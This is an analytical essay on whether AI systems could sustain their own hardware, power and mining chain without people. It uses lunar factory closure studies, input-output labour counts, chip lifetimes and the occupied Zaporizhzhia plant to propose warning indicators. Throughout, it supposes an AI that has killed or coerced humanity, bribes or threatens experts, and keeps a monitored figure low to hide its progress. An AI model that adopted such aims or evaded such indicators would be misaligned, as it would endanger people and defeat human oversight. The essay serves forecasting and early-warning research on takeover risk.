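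The NASA team drew up eleven questions to find gaps in a design. Four were whether the system could assemble all its machines, make all their parts, extract all the materials and mine all the minerals. The others covered subassemblies, transport, inspection, storage, repair, computer control and power. For each task, the team also asked whether the system could do enough of it, and do it fast enough. Whenever the answer was no, the designers would add a machine and ask the same questions about it. Applying this procedure to Globaia's map would immediately show that freight, repair and inspection are missing.

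This procedure resembles Collier's problem, and the team had a partial answer to it. Suppose the first version of a design contains *n* kinds of part, and making each kind requires, on average, *r* further kinds that are not yet on the list. If *r* is 1 or more, the list never ends. If *r* is less than 1, the total is *n* / (1 − *r*). A design that starts with 1,000 kinds of part would need 2,000 in total if *r* were 0.5 and 20,000 if it were 0.95. In practice *r* should fall as the list grows, because a lorry that serves the quartz mine can also serve the copper mine. Freitas and Gilbreath point out that the world's industrial economy, with people in it, produces all its own machines, so the list must end somewhere. They also write that the minimum size of a self-sufficient machine economy "remains unknown", and without that number nobody can say how much of today's economy belongs on the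 map.

### The last few per cent

Freitas and Zachary cite several earlier studies of manufacturing in space which concluded that factories could reach 90 to 96% closure, although those factories did not have to copy themselves. The other 4 to 10% would come from Earth. Engineers called these imports, such as microelectronics, ball bearings and precision instruments, "vitamin parts" because a factory would need them in small amounts and could not easily make them. Each is light enough to ship cheaply but takes specialised equipment to make, so a factory would have to add many machines to produce a few kilograms of its own parts.

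Raw materials show the same pattern, and here the team could calculate it. For each chemical element, the amount of soil that the factory must process to build one kilogram of machinery is

*R* = *O* / (*E* × *I*)

where *O* is the element's share of the machinery, *I* is its share of the soil, and *E* is the fraction that the factory manages to extract, which the team took to be 93%. Consider a machine that is half iron and 1% copper. Lunar soil is 13.2% iron, so about 4 kg of it contains enough iron for each kilogram of machine. It contains only 14.4 parts per million of copper, so the 1% of copper takes about 750 kg. The team made three estimates of what the factory would consist of, and on each of them 2 to 14 kg of soil per kilogram of machinery was enough for more than 90% closure. Full closure took 2,984 kg on the estimate based on the 84 elements that American industry used.

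These quantities are for the Moon. The last few per cent of materials should be much easier to obtain on Earth, which has copper ores far richer than lunar soil, and an AI would also have the refined metal already in cities. The parts would not be easier, because chips are as hard to make on Earth as anywhere, and they are the one component that AI cannot do without. A lunar factory that could make 95% of what it needed would be a success because a rocket could bring the rest, but an AI that had killed everyone would have nobody to supply the missing 5%.

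For this reason, a gauge of closure would be more useful if it reported the number of indispensable parts that the machines could not yet produce and how long the existing stock of each would last. It should not report closure by weight, because chips make up a tiny part of the mass of a data centre, let alone of a power station, and a chain could reach 99% by weight without being able to make a single chip.

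### How soon each stage would fail

If people disappeared, some stages would stop within hours, but this would not always affect running AI right away. A fab might halt almost immediately, yet data centres would carry on until their chips wore out and the spares ran out. Each stage could support AI for as long as it ran unattended, plus as long as stocks of its product lasted. AI would keep running only for the shortest of these totals among the stages essential to it.

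Communications equipment may have the shortest-lasting backup power. According to Practical Engineering (2022), a website about infrastructure, most telecommunications facilities have batteries that last 4 to 8 hours once the grid fails. Data centres and mobile base stations often have a generator as well. An AI might therefore lose contact with its robots, or with its copies elsewhere, while its own building still had power. Operators seldom publish how much generator fuel they store, so estimating how long the generators could run would require collecting each site's tank size and fuel consumption.

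Estimates of how long the grid would last are rough. Byrnes's critic, who argued with him about whether AI could restart from salvaged machines, expected the grid to collapse within days. A grid that runs mainly on dams would probably last longer than one that needs coal deliveries. AI data centres can also disturb the grid they draw on. 404 Media reports that when one disconnected from the network serving 13 American states, power flickered in homes from Washington to Chicago.

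Electrical equipment in data centres may wear out faster than its makers expected. Fortune's *AI's volatile power demand is damaging its own data centers* (2026) reports that demand as large as a town's can appear and vanish within seconds, and that these repeated swings strain the connected equipment. The strain is greatest while companies train new models, because all the chips then work in unison. An AI whose only goal was to survive could stop training and keep its power demand steady, but it would still need spare pumps, fans and transformers, and something able to install them.

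Published lifetimes for AI chips differ widely. BGR's *The Reason Why Data Center GPUs Have Such Short Lifespans* repeats a claim by an unnamed AI architect at Google that the chips last one to three years under heavy use and at most five under lighter use. Shilov's *Datacenter GPU service life can be surprisingly short* relies on the same person, so the two articles count as one piece of evidence.

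The evidence for longer lives is better, though some of it is anecdotal. Goedecke, a software engineer, notes that Google says it has eight-year-old AI chips running at full utilisation. The head of Amazon's cloud business said in February 2026 that it had never retired a server with A100 chips, which Nvidia made from 2020 to 2024. *On GPU Depreciation*, a newsletter from the vendor Ornn Compute, infers service lives of seven to nine years from the dates on which Microsoft withdrew older Nvidia chips from its cloud. Goedecke also found an online comment from someone whose university cluster had lost fewer than 20% of its GPUs in six years. If chips kept failing at that rate, half would still work after 18 years, although older chips may fail faster.

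Accounting figures are a poor guide to how long an AI could keep using its servers. Introl's *GPU Depreciation Strategies* reports that companies spread the cost of a server over about six years at Amazon, Microsoft and Google and five at Meta. These periods reflect how long a server is worth keeping for a business. Princeton CITP's *AI Chip Lifespans* explains that a chip loses its value once its electricity and cooling cost more than its output would earn. An AI with no customers and no electricity bill would go on using the chip past that point. However, these lifetimes all come from buildings where staff kept the servers cool and clean, and the servers might fail sooner without that care.

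| Stage | How long running AI could manage without people there | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Local network equipment | 4 to 8 hours after the grid fails, unless it has a generator | Typical battery life |
| Backup generators | Until the tank is empty | Fuel stock at each site |
| Public grid | Perhaps days | One critic's estimate |
| Cooling and electrical equipment | Until the first serious fault that no machine could repair or work around | Spare parts at each site |
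| AI chips | About 1 to 9 years, possibly much longer for some | Reported lifetimes in staffed data centres |
| Fabs, chemicals, wafers and the mines behind them | Until chips and spares run out | Chip lifetimes plus stocks |

The order suggests that power generation and repair without human workers are the earliest signs to look for under the first cut-off, because robots that could run a fab would be of no use to an AI whose power failed within the week. Fabs matter under the second cut-off, where an AI would have years to master them.

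### A simpler chain

The map so far shows how companies make AI hardware today, when they can buy the best component from anywhere in the world. An AI that had to make everything itself might accept worse hardware in exchange for fewer production stages. The lunar study suggests that the saving can be large. The team made one estimate based on American industry and another based directly on the composition of its own lunar factory. The second estimate included only 18 chemical elements, and full closure took 45 kg of soil per kilogram of machinery, compared with 2,984 kg in the first. The team also recommended standard parts, since making fewer kinds of part takes fewer kinds of machine.

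The most obvious way for an AI to simplify its supply chain is to give up the most advanced chips. It would then no longer need extreme ultraviolet printing machines, whose Dutch maker has no competitor, or many of the specialised suppliers behind them. But it would have less computing power. If chips have doubled their computing per watt every two years, a chain that made ten-year-old designs would be five doublings behind and get 1/32 as much computing from the same electricity. It could run 1/32 as many copies of the AI, or build 32 times as much generating capacity and the mines and factories to go with it. Under the third cut-off, this extra building could cancel the benefit of simplifying, because the chain would have fewer kinds of stage but far more of each. An AI that only wanted to replace what wore out might still find the simpler chain worthwhile, provided that it had enough computing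 left to control its robots.

An AI could also trade computing for simplicity by using its chips more gently. If running them at half load extended their life from three years to five, the AI would have half the computing at any moment, but its fabs would have to replace 40% fewer chips each year.

On-site power could also end AI's dependence on the public grid. Solar panels and batteries beside a data centre would replace hundreds of kilometres of power lines, and gas turbines could do the same as long as fuel kept arriving. Companies are already trying this for their own reasons, but Axios' *Cracks appear in the vision of off-grid AI data centers* (2026) reports that investors have little insight into how reliable such sites are. A data centre with no grid connection also has no outside power supply when its own equipment fails.

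If AI can run on a simpler supply chain, a measure based only on the most advanced chip fabs will overstate how much AI depends on people. The map should therefore include at least one deliberately simple chain that uses older chips, common materials and local power, even if no company would choose to operate that way. Many older fabs exist, so researchers could survey how automated they are instead of guessing about hypothetical plants.

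## Counting the people the chain still needs

A map of the AI production chain shows which industries AI depends on, but not how many people. Two ways of counting them can give very different answers for the same mine or factory. *Attributed labour* is the share of today's workers, direct and upstream, whose work goes into AI hardware and the power it uses. The *minimum crew* is the smallest number of people needed to keep a plant, or the whole chain, running. Attributed labour is easier to estimate because statistical offices already collect much of the data. The minimum crew is closer to what Ajeya Cotra wants to know, since an AI would have to keep these people alive and working.

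### Why the two counts diverge

Suppose a copper mine employs 1,000 people and 1% of its ore ends up in AI hardware. The attributed labour is 10 people, but 10 people could not run the mine. Someone has to pump out the water, ventilate the tunnels and repair the crusher, however little ore the mine produces. If 600 of the jobs are fixed and the other 400 vary in proportion to output, the mine would still need 604 people to produce only the ore used in AI hardware.

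Let *F* be a plant's fixed jobs, *V* the jobs that vary with output, and *s* the share of output that goes to AI. Attributed labour is *s*(*F* + *V*), while the minimum crew is *F* + *sV*. The difference, *F*(1 − *s*), is largest when a plant has a large fixed crew and sends only a small share of its output to AI. Many of the mines and chemical works far up the supply chain probably fit this description.

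An AI that could reorganise the industry would need fewer people. If 100 such mines each sent 1% of their ore to AI, keeping them all open at that low output would take 60,400 people. A single mine at full capacity could supply the same amount of ore with 1,000. But an AI could not concentrate production like this if only one site made a particular product, or if each mine supplied a different mineral. Timothy B. Lee objects to small estimates because of such cases. He told Cotra in their interview that if AI needs a resource from a mine in Chile, someone has to be at that mine to do whatever the machines can't.

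The minimum crew can also be smaller than attributed labour, which includes salespeople, accountants and the builders of next year's data centres. AI could keep running without any of them. If it only had to keep its existing machines going, it could also do without chipmakers until its chips and spares ran out.

The minimum crew cannot be worked out from how much machines add to production. Farms would produce nothing without farmers, and Cotra writes in Planned Obsolescence that yields would probably also fall by well over 90% without machinery. These losses add up to more than 100% because people and machines each make the other more productive. So even if an industry would lose 90% of its output without machines, that doesn't mean it is 90% of the way to running without people.

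### Tracing workers through their suppliers

Economists estimate attributed labour with input-output analysis, which Wassily Leontief developed in the 1930s. As *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) explains, analysts ask every business what it buys and from whom, then add up the answers to show what each industry buys from every other. In 1945 Leontief used such tables to project how much steel the United States would need in 1950, and he was right to within a couple of percentage points. Military planners then used the method to study how fast industry could mobilise for war.

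The same tables can show how many workers an order employs, including those at the suppliers and at the suppliers' own suppliers. The formula is

*L* = *l*(*I* − *A*)⁻¹*d*

where:

- *L* is the total number of workers.
- *l* is a row of numbers giving the workers each industry employs per $1m of its output.
- *A* is a table of what industries use up. Each column describes one industry, and its entries are the dollars of each input that the industry needs to make $1 of output.
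- *I* is the identity matrix, a table with ones down the diagonal and zeros elsewhere.
- *d* is a column listing the order, in millions of dollars from each industry.

The term (*I* − *A*)⁻¹ is called the Leontief inverse. Multiplying it by *d* gives how much each industry must produce to fill the order and supply the others.

An example is an economy with only two industries, chips and power. Making $1 of chips takes $0.20 of power, and making $1 of power takes $0.10 of chips. Chipmaking employs 2 workers per $1m of output, and power employs 3. The order is for $100m of chips and $50m of power.

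Filling the order directly takes 350 workers, 200 in chips and 150 in power. But the chipmakers need $20m of power and the power companies need $5m of chips, and supplying these takes another 70 workers. Producing those supplies requires $1m of power and $2m of chips, which adds 7 workers, and the next round adds fewer than two. The total approaches 429, so counting only the 350 direct workers would miss nearly a fifth of the workforce.

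| | Chips | Power | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order | $100m | $50m | $150m |
| Output needed, including supplies | $107.1m | $71.4m | $178.6m |
| Workers if suppliers are ignored | 200 | 150 | 350 |
| Workers including suppliers | 214 | 214 | 429 |
| Workers after machines take over 90% of chip work | 21 | 214 | 236 |

(Rounding accounts for the small differences in the totals.)

If machines take over 90% of the work in chipmaking, the total number of workers falls by only 45%, because half of them work in electric power. Fully automating chipmaking would still leave 214 people. A highly automated chip factory is therefore weak evidence that the whole chain can do without people.

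The calculation also assumes that automation leaves the factory's other needs unchanged, but robots use electricity. If they raised the factory's electricity use from $0.20 to $0.30 per $1 of chips, the total would be 269 workers instead of 236, because the power industry would need more workers.

The formula assumes that employment changes in proportion to output, so the result is attributed labour. It treats the copper mine as if it could supply 1% of its ore with 10 people. To estimate the minimum crew, researchers would have to replace the figure for workers per $1m with two figures, one for fixed jobs and one for jobs that vary with output. They would also have to visit plants to find out which jobs are which.

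### A rough estimate

A serious estimate would start from national input-output tables. The US tables cover 402 industries, which is detailed by the standards of economics but too coarse to separate AI chips from other chips. According to Binder, the newest tables describe 2017, before the rush to build AI data centres, because the Census Bureau runs the underlying survey every five years and the tables take years to build.

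The tables record purchases in dollars, and AI chips can sell for far more than they cost to make. Assuming that a dollar of AI chips requires as many workers as the average dollar of other chips would therefore count too many people. Machinery and buildings also need separate treatment because statisticians record them in companion tables. Unless researchers add the replacement of worn-out equipment to *A*, the count will barely include the people who make chip-printing machines.

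Because the chain crosses many borders, the estimate would also need multi-country tables, which link each country's industries to their foreign suppliers. The compilers of these tables usually have to merge industries into broader groups to make national statistics compatible, which makes AI hardware even harder to isolate. One alternative is to apply American figures everywhere. *The AI Industrial Explosion*, a series of posts about how fast an automated economy could grow, uses US tables on the grounds that any industrial economy manufactures things in broadly similar ways. That is reasonable for the steel in a lorry but less so for labour, because a mine in a poor country may employ many times as many people per ton of ore as an American one. The estimate would therefore need employment figures for each industry in each country, including contractors and informal miners.

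Money spent on AI hardware becomes someone's income along the chain, so dividing annual spending by average output per worker gives a crude estimate of how many workers it supports. The world has about 3.5 billion workers and produces a little over $110 trillion a year, or roughly 30 workers per $1m. The United States has between 5 and 6 workers per $1m. If the world spent $1 trillion a year on AI hardware, its buildings and its power, that would support 5 or 6 million workers at American productivity and 30 million at the world average. If half of the spending were unusually high profit, which employs almost nobody, the lower figure would fall to about 3 million. The range of 3 to 30 million depends on the assumed spending, and it does not measure the minimum crew needed to run the chain.

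Staffing at one nuclear plant gives a rough idea of how many of these workers are in power stations. The Zaporizhzhia plant in Ukraine employed 11,500 people in full operation, according to World Nuclear News' *Staff levels at Zaporizhzhia in spotlight*. With six reactors of about one gigawatt each, it needed roughly 1,900 people per gigawatt. If AI data centres drew 50 gigawatts, all from plants like this one, those plants would employ about 96,000 people. The true number is probably lower, since the plant's current managers told the IAEA, the UN's nuclear agency, that Russian nuclear plants normally employ far fewer people than Ukrainian ones. If the total is in the millions, most of the workers must be elsewhere, in manufacturing, construction, mining, transport and the grid.

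### How small the crew could become

Cotra guesses that today's AI systems need tens of millions of people. That is near the top of the range above, or beyond it, but she is counting the people AI could not do without, and the mine example shows how that number could exceed attributed labour. Lee did not dispute her figure in their interview, but the two disagree about how far it could fall.

Cotra imagines an AI civilisation in which millions of robots do the physical work and only thousands of people fill the gaps, much as someone in today's almost fully automated factories still picks things up and puts them down. She worries about coerced or willing helpers once the number of people needed falls to thousands or hundreds. Lee thinks thousands is far too low. He put the number at tens of millions even for a society in which people simply followed an AI's instructions, though later in the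 conversation he said he did not know whether it was millions, tens of millions or hundreds of millions.

Simple arithmetic illustrates his argument about scattered tasks. Keeping one person on duty day and night takes about five employees, since a week has 168 hours. If the chain ran through 20,000 sites and each needed one person on duty, it would need 100,000 people. A total of 1,000 people could staff only 200 such sites worldwide, counting every mine, port, substation and factory.

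This supports Lee if each site needs someone there all the time. But the work that machines can't do may be mostly fixing rare faults, and if each site needed a person for only one day a month, a travelling technician could look after about 20 sites. The minimum number of people the chain needs therefore depends partly on how long each site can wait for a repair.

Lee also doubts that an AI would need a crew of 1,000 for long. If it needed only a thousand human bodies, he says, it could use humanoid robots that broke down every week and keep repairing or replacing them. On this view, the number of people would fall quickly from many thousands to none, and an alarm set at 1,000 would leave little time to act. The argument assumes that people still do the remaining jobs because robots are too expensive or unreliable, not because no robot can do them.

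A human crew would also need other people to feed, house and treat it, so the chain would again include farming and medicine. If each person, including the support staff, needed the work of 0.3 others, a crew of 1,000 would grow to 1,000 / (1 − 0.3), or about 1,430. This is the same calculation as for chips and power, with people as one of the products.

### Experts or followers of instructions

The remaining workers' power would depend on whether an AI needed their expertise. If it had all the knowledge itself, it could choose from billions of people to replace anyone who refused to work. If it needed experts, they could bargain with it or sabotage the work in ways it might not notice, but it would have fewer people to find, bribe or threaten.

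Which of these describes the chain today may vary by machine. Lee believes thousands of people in Taiwan each look after very specific things, such as the settings one machine needs to avoid a particular fault. AI systems could learn these settings from factory data, but someone would have to check whether they had. Cotra expects a period in which robots do much of the work and it is "not clear how irreplaceable the few remaining humans are".

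The answer to her question about how many people could drop dead without harming the AIs also depends on which people die, because some jobs require rare expertise. Suppose the chain has 100 indispensable jobs, each of which only five people in the world can do, and half of humanity dies at random. The chance that at least one of the five survives is 1 − 0.5⁵, or about 97%. The chance that this is true for all 100 jobs is (1 − 0.5⁵)¹⁰⁰, or about 4%. The minimum crew in this example is 100 people, yet the chain would probably stop with four billion people still alive. An AI could rely on a crew of 100 only if it could choose who survived or teach new people quickly. A headcount should therefore list, for each essential job, how many people can do it and how long a newcomer would take to learn it.

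### A reduced crew under coercion

The Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant is an example of a complex site that has had to manage with fewer people since 2022, some of them under duress. Russian forces seized it in the first weeks of the invasion of Ukraine, and Rosatom, Russia's state nuclear company, took over its operation. Employees came under pressure, sometimes physical, to sign contracts with Rosatom, according to Energoatom, the Ukrainian state company that legally owns the plant. The Kyiv Independent's *Loss of specialists at occupied Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant 'not a major issue'* (2026) also cites the Ukrainian human rights group Truth Hounds, which counted at least 78 power plant workers whom the occupiers had illegally detained and abused. According to the US Department of Energy (2024), Ukrainians who had not signed a contract and accepted Russian citizenship could no longer enter the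 plant from February 2024.

More than half of the Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant's employees left, according to Energoatom in The Kyiv Independent's *Russian-occupied Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant left with just 22 reactor operators*. Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's director general, estimated that the staff numbered 3,000 or fewer by January 2023 (The Kyiv Independent's *IAEA*, 2023). The staff recovered to about 5,000 in 2024. In February 2026 the plant's communications director told RIA Novosti, a Russian state news agency, that about 4,500 people worked there.

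This crew has kept the reactors safe enough to avoid a major accident. All six are in cold shutdown, meaning the chain reaction has stopped and the coolant is below boiling point, but the fuel still gives off heat and needs cooling. The IAEA's *Nuclear Safety, Security and Safeguards in Ukraine* (2025) describes wells that supply cooling water, regular tests of the emergency generators and the replacement of a broken well pump within a week. When the plant lost its only connection to the grid on 4 July 2025, the diesel generators started automatically and supplied it for almost four hours. The site had enough fuel to run them for about 20 days. World Nuclear News' *IAEA seeks fresh local ceasefire for Zaporizhzhia power line repairs* (2026) reports that by November 2026 the plant had needed its emergency generators 28 times since the war began.

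The crew has struggled more with maintenance. In the IAEA's *Update 157*, from May 2023, Grossi said that the plant had enough operators for its shutdown state but that running it for long with only essential staff was "not sustainable". The plant had not followed its maintenance programme for many months and lacked spare parts and the outside contractors who used to do some of the work. More than two years later, the IAEA still found maintenance less thorough than it would expect in normal operation, and a wait for spare parts had delayed the annual work on the generators. An AI that kept only the operators in a control room could expect similar trouble to build up over months and years.

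The plant could not have powered an AI. It generates no electricity and has to draw power to cool its fuel, as Reuters' *IAEA working with Russia, Ukraine on ceasefire to repair power link* (2026) explains. A workforce about two fifths of its original size therefore produces none of the original output. A shortage of staff is not the only reason, since the plant cannot restart any reactor until it has solved its problems with cooling water and outside power, according to IAEA's *Update 297* (2025). The case shows how many people have been keeping a shut plant safe, but it doesn't show how few could run a working one.

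Energoatom and the IAEA disagree about whether even the present crew is adequate. Before the war the plant had 159 licensed specialists, the only people authorised to operate the reactors directly. Energoatom says that only 22 remain, far too few for safety. Grossi said in April 2026 that the plant was "adequately staffed, considering it is in cold shutdown". Both statements could be accurate if Energoatom counts only the specialists from before the war. Nuclear Engineering International reports that Russian rules require at least three people in each control room during cold shutdown. The six control rooms therefore need 18 people at a time and about 90 to cover every shift. Twenty-two people could not do this, but IAEA inspectors found the required three in each room, so operators with Russian authorisation must be filling most of the posts. It is uncertain how well they know the plant,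 because the IAEA reported in 2024 that its inspectors could not speak freely with control-room staff.

Those 159 specialists were about 1.4% of the workforce, and the US Department of Energy warned that losing even a few experienced operators could greatly affect safety. Coercion helped to drive such people away. Rosatom could compensate for the losses because it could draw on a whole national industry. The Kyiv Independent's *Russian workers turn occupied Zaporizhzhia nuclear power plant into 'resort'* (2026) identified men at the site who had worked at the Kursk and Rostov nuclear plants in Russia, and the plant's spare parts also come from Russia. The plant therefore depends on more people than the 4,500 on site. An AI that had reduced the world's workforce to a few thousand people would have no other industry to supply replacements for those who escaped, although it might provide some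 of their expertise itself.

### Why employment can rise as dependence falls

The number of workers at Zaporizhzhia fell along with output, but in an expanding AI industry it could rise even as machines took over most of the work. Binder, who studies risks from advanced AI at the grantmaker Coefficient Giving, points out that if people still have to do one task in 20, production can grow 20-fold before it needs more workers, because those who did the other 19 tasks can move to the remaining one.

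Imagine a chain with 10 million workers in which machines take over 19 of every 20 tasks. Producing the same output then takes only 500,000 people. If output grows 20-fold, all 10 million still have jobs, and if it grows 30-fold, employment rises to 15 million. Anyone who watched only total employment might conclude that AI was becoming more dependent on people, even though the number needed to sustain the original amount of AI hardware had fallen by 95%. Binder thinks it plausible that people would crowd into factories during the early boom, as investors competed for construction workers and idle plants reopened.

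Output can grow the full 20-fold only if every displaced worker can do the remaining task. The economists Jones and Tonetti model every task as essential, so total production stays finite even if the output of some tasks is infinite. The tasks that machines can't do are the "weak links" that limit total production. If people do a share *s* of the tasks and a fraction *f* of the displaced workers can switch to them, output can grow by a factor of (*s* + *f*(1 − *s*)) / *s* before new workers are needed. If *s* is one in 20, that factor is 20 when everyone can switch, but only 2.9 when one in ten can. If the remaining task is tuning a chip-printing machine, the factor may be close to 1 until someone trains more engineers.

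To separate the AI industry's growth from its dependence on people, researchers would need to count the people required to sustain a fixed amount of AI. Cotra suggests estimating how many bodies, machines and power plants it takes to sustain an AI population of millions. The estimate would work better if it also held the amount of hardware fixed, since more efficient chips would let fewer workers sustain the same number of AIs even if no factory had automated anything.

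The count should assume the smallest number of chips an AI could run on and still be dangerous, which may be far fewer than companies now operate. An AI with no customers could switch off most of its chips and let go of the workers whose jobs vary with output, but it would still need the crews that every essential mine, power station and factory requires regardless of output.

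## Choosing measures of how well industry runs without people

Estimating the minimum crew takes plant visits, which are slow and expensive to repeat. To update a measure every year, researchers need figures that are easier to collect but still reflect how much industry depends on people. They can judge a candidate measure by whether it tracks that dependence or only something that tends to accompany it, whether outsiders can observe it, how easily someone could distort it, and whether it changes early enough to be a leading indicator.

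Several parties might have a reason to distort a measure of industrial automation. A company might understate its automation to avoid regulation, and a government might exaggerate its own for prestige. An AI that expected people to watch a particular figure could keep that figure low while making progress that it didn't capture.

### Robot density

Robot density, the number of industrial robots per 10,000 manufacturing workers, is the most widely published candidate. The latest world average is 152, for 2025, according to the International Federation of Robotics' *Robot Density Highest in South Korea, Singapore and Germany* (2026). South Korea has the highest density, at 1,066, or about one robot for every nine workers. In *Global Robot Density in Factories Doubled in Seven Years* (2024), the federation, a trade association, called the measure a "barometer" of automation.

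The new average is lower than the 177 that The Economist's *Manufacturing's 'ChatGPT moment' has arrived* gave for 2024 because the estimate of the number of workers changed. The number of robots at work rose by 9% in 2025, to 5 million, according to InfoCom's *Στα 5 εκατ. τα βιομηχανικά ρομπότ που λειτουργούσαν παγκοσμίως το 2025* (2026). New workforce data from China's statistics bureau lowered that country's density, according to Demaitre's *IFR reports robot density increase across Europe, Asia, and the Americas* (2026). The federation put China's density at 470 robots per 10,000 workers for 2023 but at only 166 for 2024.

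China has about 2 million industrial robots, so a density of 166 implies about 120 million manufacturing workers, while 470 implies only 43 million. The federation's *Robot Density Surges in Europe, Asia and Americas* also put the world average for 2024 at 132 instead of 177. With 4.7 million robots worldwide, the lower average implies about 90 million more workers, and China's revision probably accounts for most of them. An alarm set at 170 would have gone off with the old worker count and stopped with the new one, even with no change in the number of robots.

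Robot density would not be a good measure of dependence on people even with perfect workforce data. Our World in Data's *Industrial robots in operation per 1,000 employees* (2026) defines industrial robots as reprogrammable machines that can move in three or more directions. This excludes conveyors, chemical reactors and most of the equipment in a power station, so a chemical plant could have no robots and still need very few people. The measure also covers only manufacturing, which leaves out mines, power plants and ports. Within manufacturing, it may miss the outside contractors who repair a factory's machines.

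A factory can also have many robots and still need people. In the 1980s General Motors built a factory in Saginaw, Michigan, that it meant to run with no workers. According to The Economist, the robots could not tell car models apart or fit bumpers, and the company eventually closed the plant. A Siemens factory in Amberg, Germany, has been far more successful. It makes about 20 times as much as it did in 1989 with roughly the same number of workers, so each product takes about 95% less labour. But that reduction does not show whether the factory could run for a day without those workers.

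### Unattended running time

Unattended running time, which is how long a plant keeps producing before a person must intervene, comes closer to measuring how well industry runs without people. But a chain of plants can have a short unattended running time even if every plant in it has a long one. Suppose a chain has 100 essential stages and each needs a person once every 1,000 hours, or about every six weeks. If these needs arise at random, some stage will need a person every 10 hours on average.

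If each of *n* stages in a chain runs for *M* hours on average before it needs help, the chain runs for *M* / *n* hours on average before one of them does. For a chain of 100 stages to average a year, each stage would have to average a century.

Stocks delay the shortage that a fault causes. Suppose each of the chain's 100 stages supplies a data centre directly, and the data centre holds 30 days' worth of every product. The first fault still comes after about 10 hours, but the data centre does not run short of anything until about 730 hours. That gives a technician a month to arrive, but if no people are available, it only postpones the stoppage. Stocks help least with electricity, because nobody stores a month's supply of it, although some power stations stockpile fuel.

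Spare machines can help even more than their number suggests. If each stage has one spare that starts by itself when the working machine fails, the chain stops only when two faults occur at the same stage. This resembles the birthday problem, in which a surprisingly small group is likely to include two people with the same birthday. With 100 stages, it takes about 13 faults on average before two occur at the same stage. At one fault every 10 hours, the chain runs for about 130 hours instead of 10. The benefit disappears if one cause, such as a bad software update, disables a machine and its spare together.

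Plants could estimate unattended running time from records that many already keep, such as alarms, repair orders and entries to the building. Staff sometimes step in when a machine would have recovered without them, which makes the estimate too short. They also service machines before anything breaks, which makes it too long, because a plant that has just run for 1,000 hours after a full service might not manage another 1,000 without one. A company could inflate the figure by ignoring faults that its engineers fixed over the internet, so the records need to include remote help.

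Unattended running time should start to rise long before a plant can do without people, but its future course is harder to predict. In the interview with Cotra and Lee, Lee recalls that about ten years ago Waymo's self-driving taxi software handled 99% of cases correctly, and that it was very hard to predict when it would reach 99.99%. That improvement cuts failures a hundredfold, equivalent to extending a plant's unattended running time from 10 hours to 1,000.

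### Retained output

Retained output is the share of a plant's normal output that would continue if all people were removed, and it depends on how long they have been gone. Cotra suggests in Planned Obsolescence that if AI agents had to do all AI research by themselves today, progress would probably halt within weeks. Retained output in AI research might therefore be substantial on the first day and zero after two months. A wind farm's output could decline in the same way over several years. Any figure for retained output therefore needs to be given for a specific period, such as a day, a month or a year.

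Let *Y* be a plant's normal output, *M* its output when the machines run without people, and *H* its output when people work without the machines. Retained output is *M* / *Y*. The plant reaches Cotra's adequacy when *M* > 0, parity when *M* > *H* and supremacy when *M* > *Y*.

Parity can therefore come when retained output is still very low. A plant that normally makes 100 units a day, but would make 5 without people and 2 without machines, has passed parity with a retained output of 5%. Cotra's standard for the "full automation" of AI research is much more demanding, requiring that removing people would slow progress by no more than 25%. She describes this as somewhat beyond parity.

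Applying parity to a factory also requires deciding which machines to remove. Cotra's definition compares losing the people with losing the AIs. If *H* means output without any machinery, it is zero for a chip factory, so parity and adequacy occur at the same time. If people lose only the AI systems and keep the ordinary equipment, parity comes later. That version is more useful because it adds information that adequacy does not provide.

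People may not notice when industry becomes able to run without them, because few owners would test for it. But factories sometimes run without staff anyway, during strikes, evacuations or night shifts with nobody on the floor. Inspectors could study these occasions, or arrange drills in which all staff, including remote workers, leave the machines alone until something goes wrong. A drill could last for hours or days, but few owners would risk their equipment in one that lasted months.

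Retained output has a drawback as a warning sign, because it stays at zero until adequacy and may then rise quickly. Cotra expects automated research to produce AIs that can learn physical skills from far less data than today's systems need. After that, she thinks, moving AI production from adequacy to supremacy would mainly require deploying AI widely and building enough robots and other machinery for it to operate. An alarm set at supremacy would come far too late, because by then, she writes, every country would rely on a fully automated military, and AIs that wanted to take over could do so easily.

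### Published automation scales

Some industries already grade their machinery by how much a person has to do. Engineering bodies and regulators developed these scales mainly for safety, and the same number can mean different things on different scales.

| Machinery | Scale | Where people are still needed | Top of the scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Road vehicles | SAE International, levels 0 to 5 | Up to level 3, someone must drive or be ready to take over | Level 4 drives itself under set conditions; level 5 does so wherever a person could drive |
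| Urban trains | Grades of automation 0 to 4 | Up to grade 2, a driver; at grade 3, an attendant on board | Grade 4 runs with no staff on board |
| Ships | International Maritime Organization, degrees 1 to 4 | At degrees 1 and 2, seafarers on board; at degree 3, people who control the ship from elsewhere | Degree 4 makes its own decisions |
| Mining machines | ISO 17757, two classes | A semi-autonomous machine needs an operator for some of its tasks | An autonomous machine does its normal work without an operator |

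A degree 3 ship and a grade 4 train both travel with no staff on board, but a person controls the ship remotely, while the train drives itself. Averaging numbers from different scales would be meaningless, so it would be better to convert each grade into a description of who must be present, who controls the machine remotely, and how long it can run if neither does anything.

These scales are easy to observe and show progress early, but they grade only the driving or operation of a machine, not its upkeep. A metro at the highest grade still needs people to inspect the track and repair the trains. The mining standard covers individual machines, so a mine whose lorries all drive themselves could still need people to drill, lay explosives and change tyres.

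### Remote operation and control by AI

A site with no workers on it can still depend on people who operate its machines remotely. If drivers in a distant city steer a mine's lorries, a survey of the pit will count no workers, even though the lorries stop when the drivers go home. The survey has to include everyone who controls machinery from elsewhere and record how often they step in. A mine depends much less on people if one supervisor helps 50 lorries once a day than if each lorry has its own remote driver.

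But remote operation removes a physical obstacle to replacing people. The lorries already have cameras, motors and a network connection, so an AI that could drive them might replace the remote drivers through a software update alone. It could not replace the mechanics who repair the lorries unless the mine already had suitable robots. The gauge should therefore have separate figures for remote and hands-on jobs, because the remote jobs could disappear with less warning.

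Measures can also distinguish machinery that repeats a fixed program from machinery that AI directs or could seize. A dam running a fixed control program might keep generating power after people left, and an AI could use the electricity without controlling the dam. But a factory with a fixed program could not switch to making a part that the AI had run out of. Fixed automation helps keep existing AI running, but growth requires machinery that an AI can put to new uses.

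Factories are acquiring more of this adaptable machinery. The Economist reports that Foxconn, a Taiwanese electronics manufacturer, took robots that had fitted the home button on older iPhones and repurposed them to install microchips. Hitachi has introduced software that collects data from sensors and cameras across a factory and can alter operations in response. Changes like these make a factory easier for an AI to direct, but they would not affect robot density because they add no robots.

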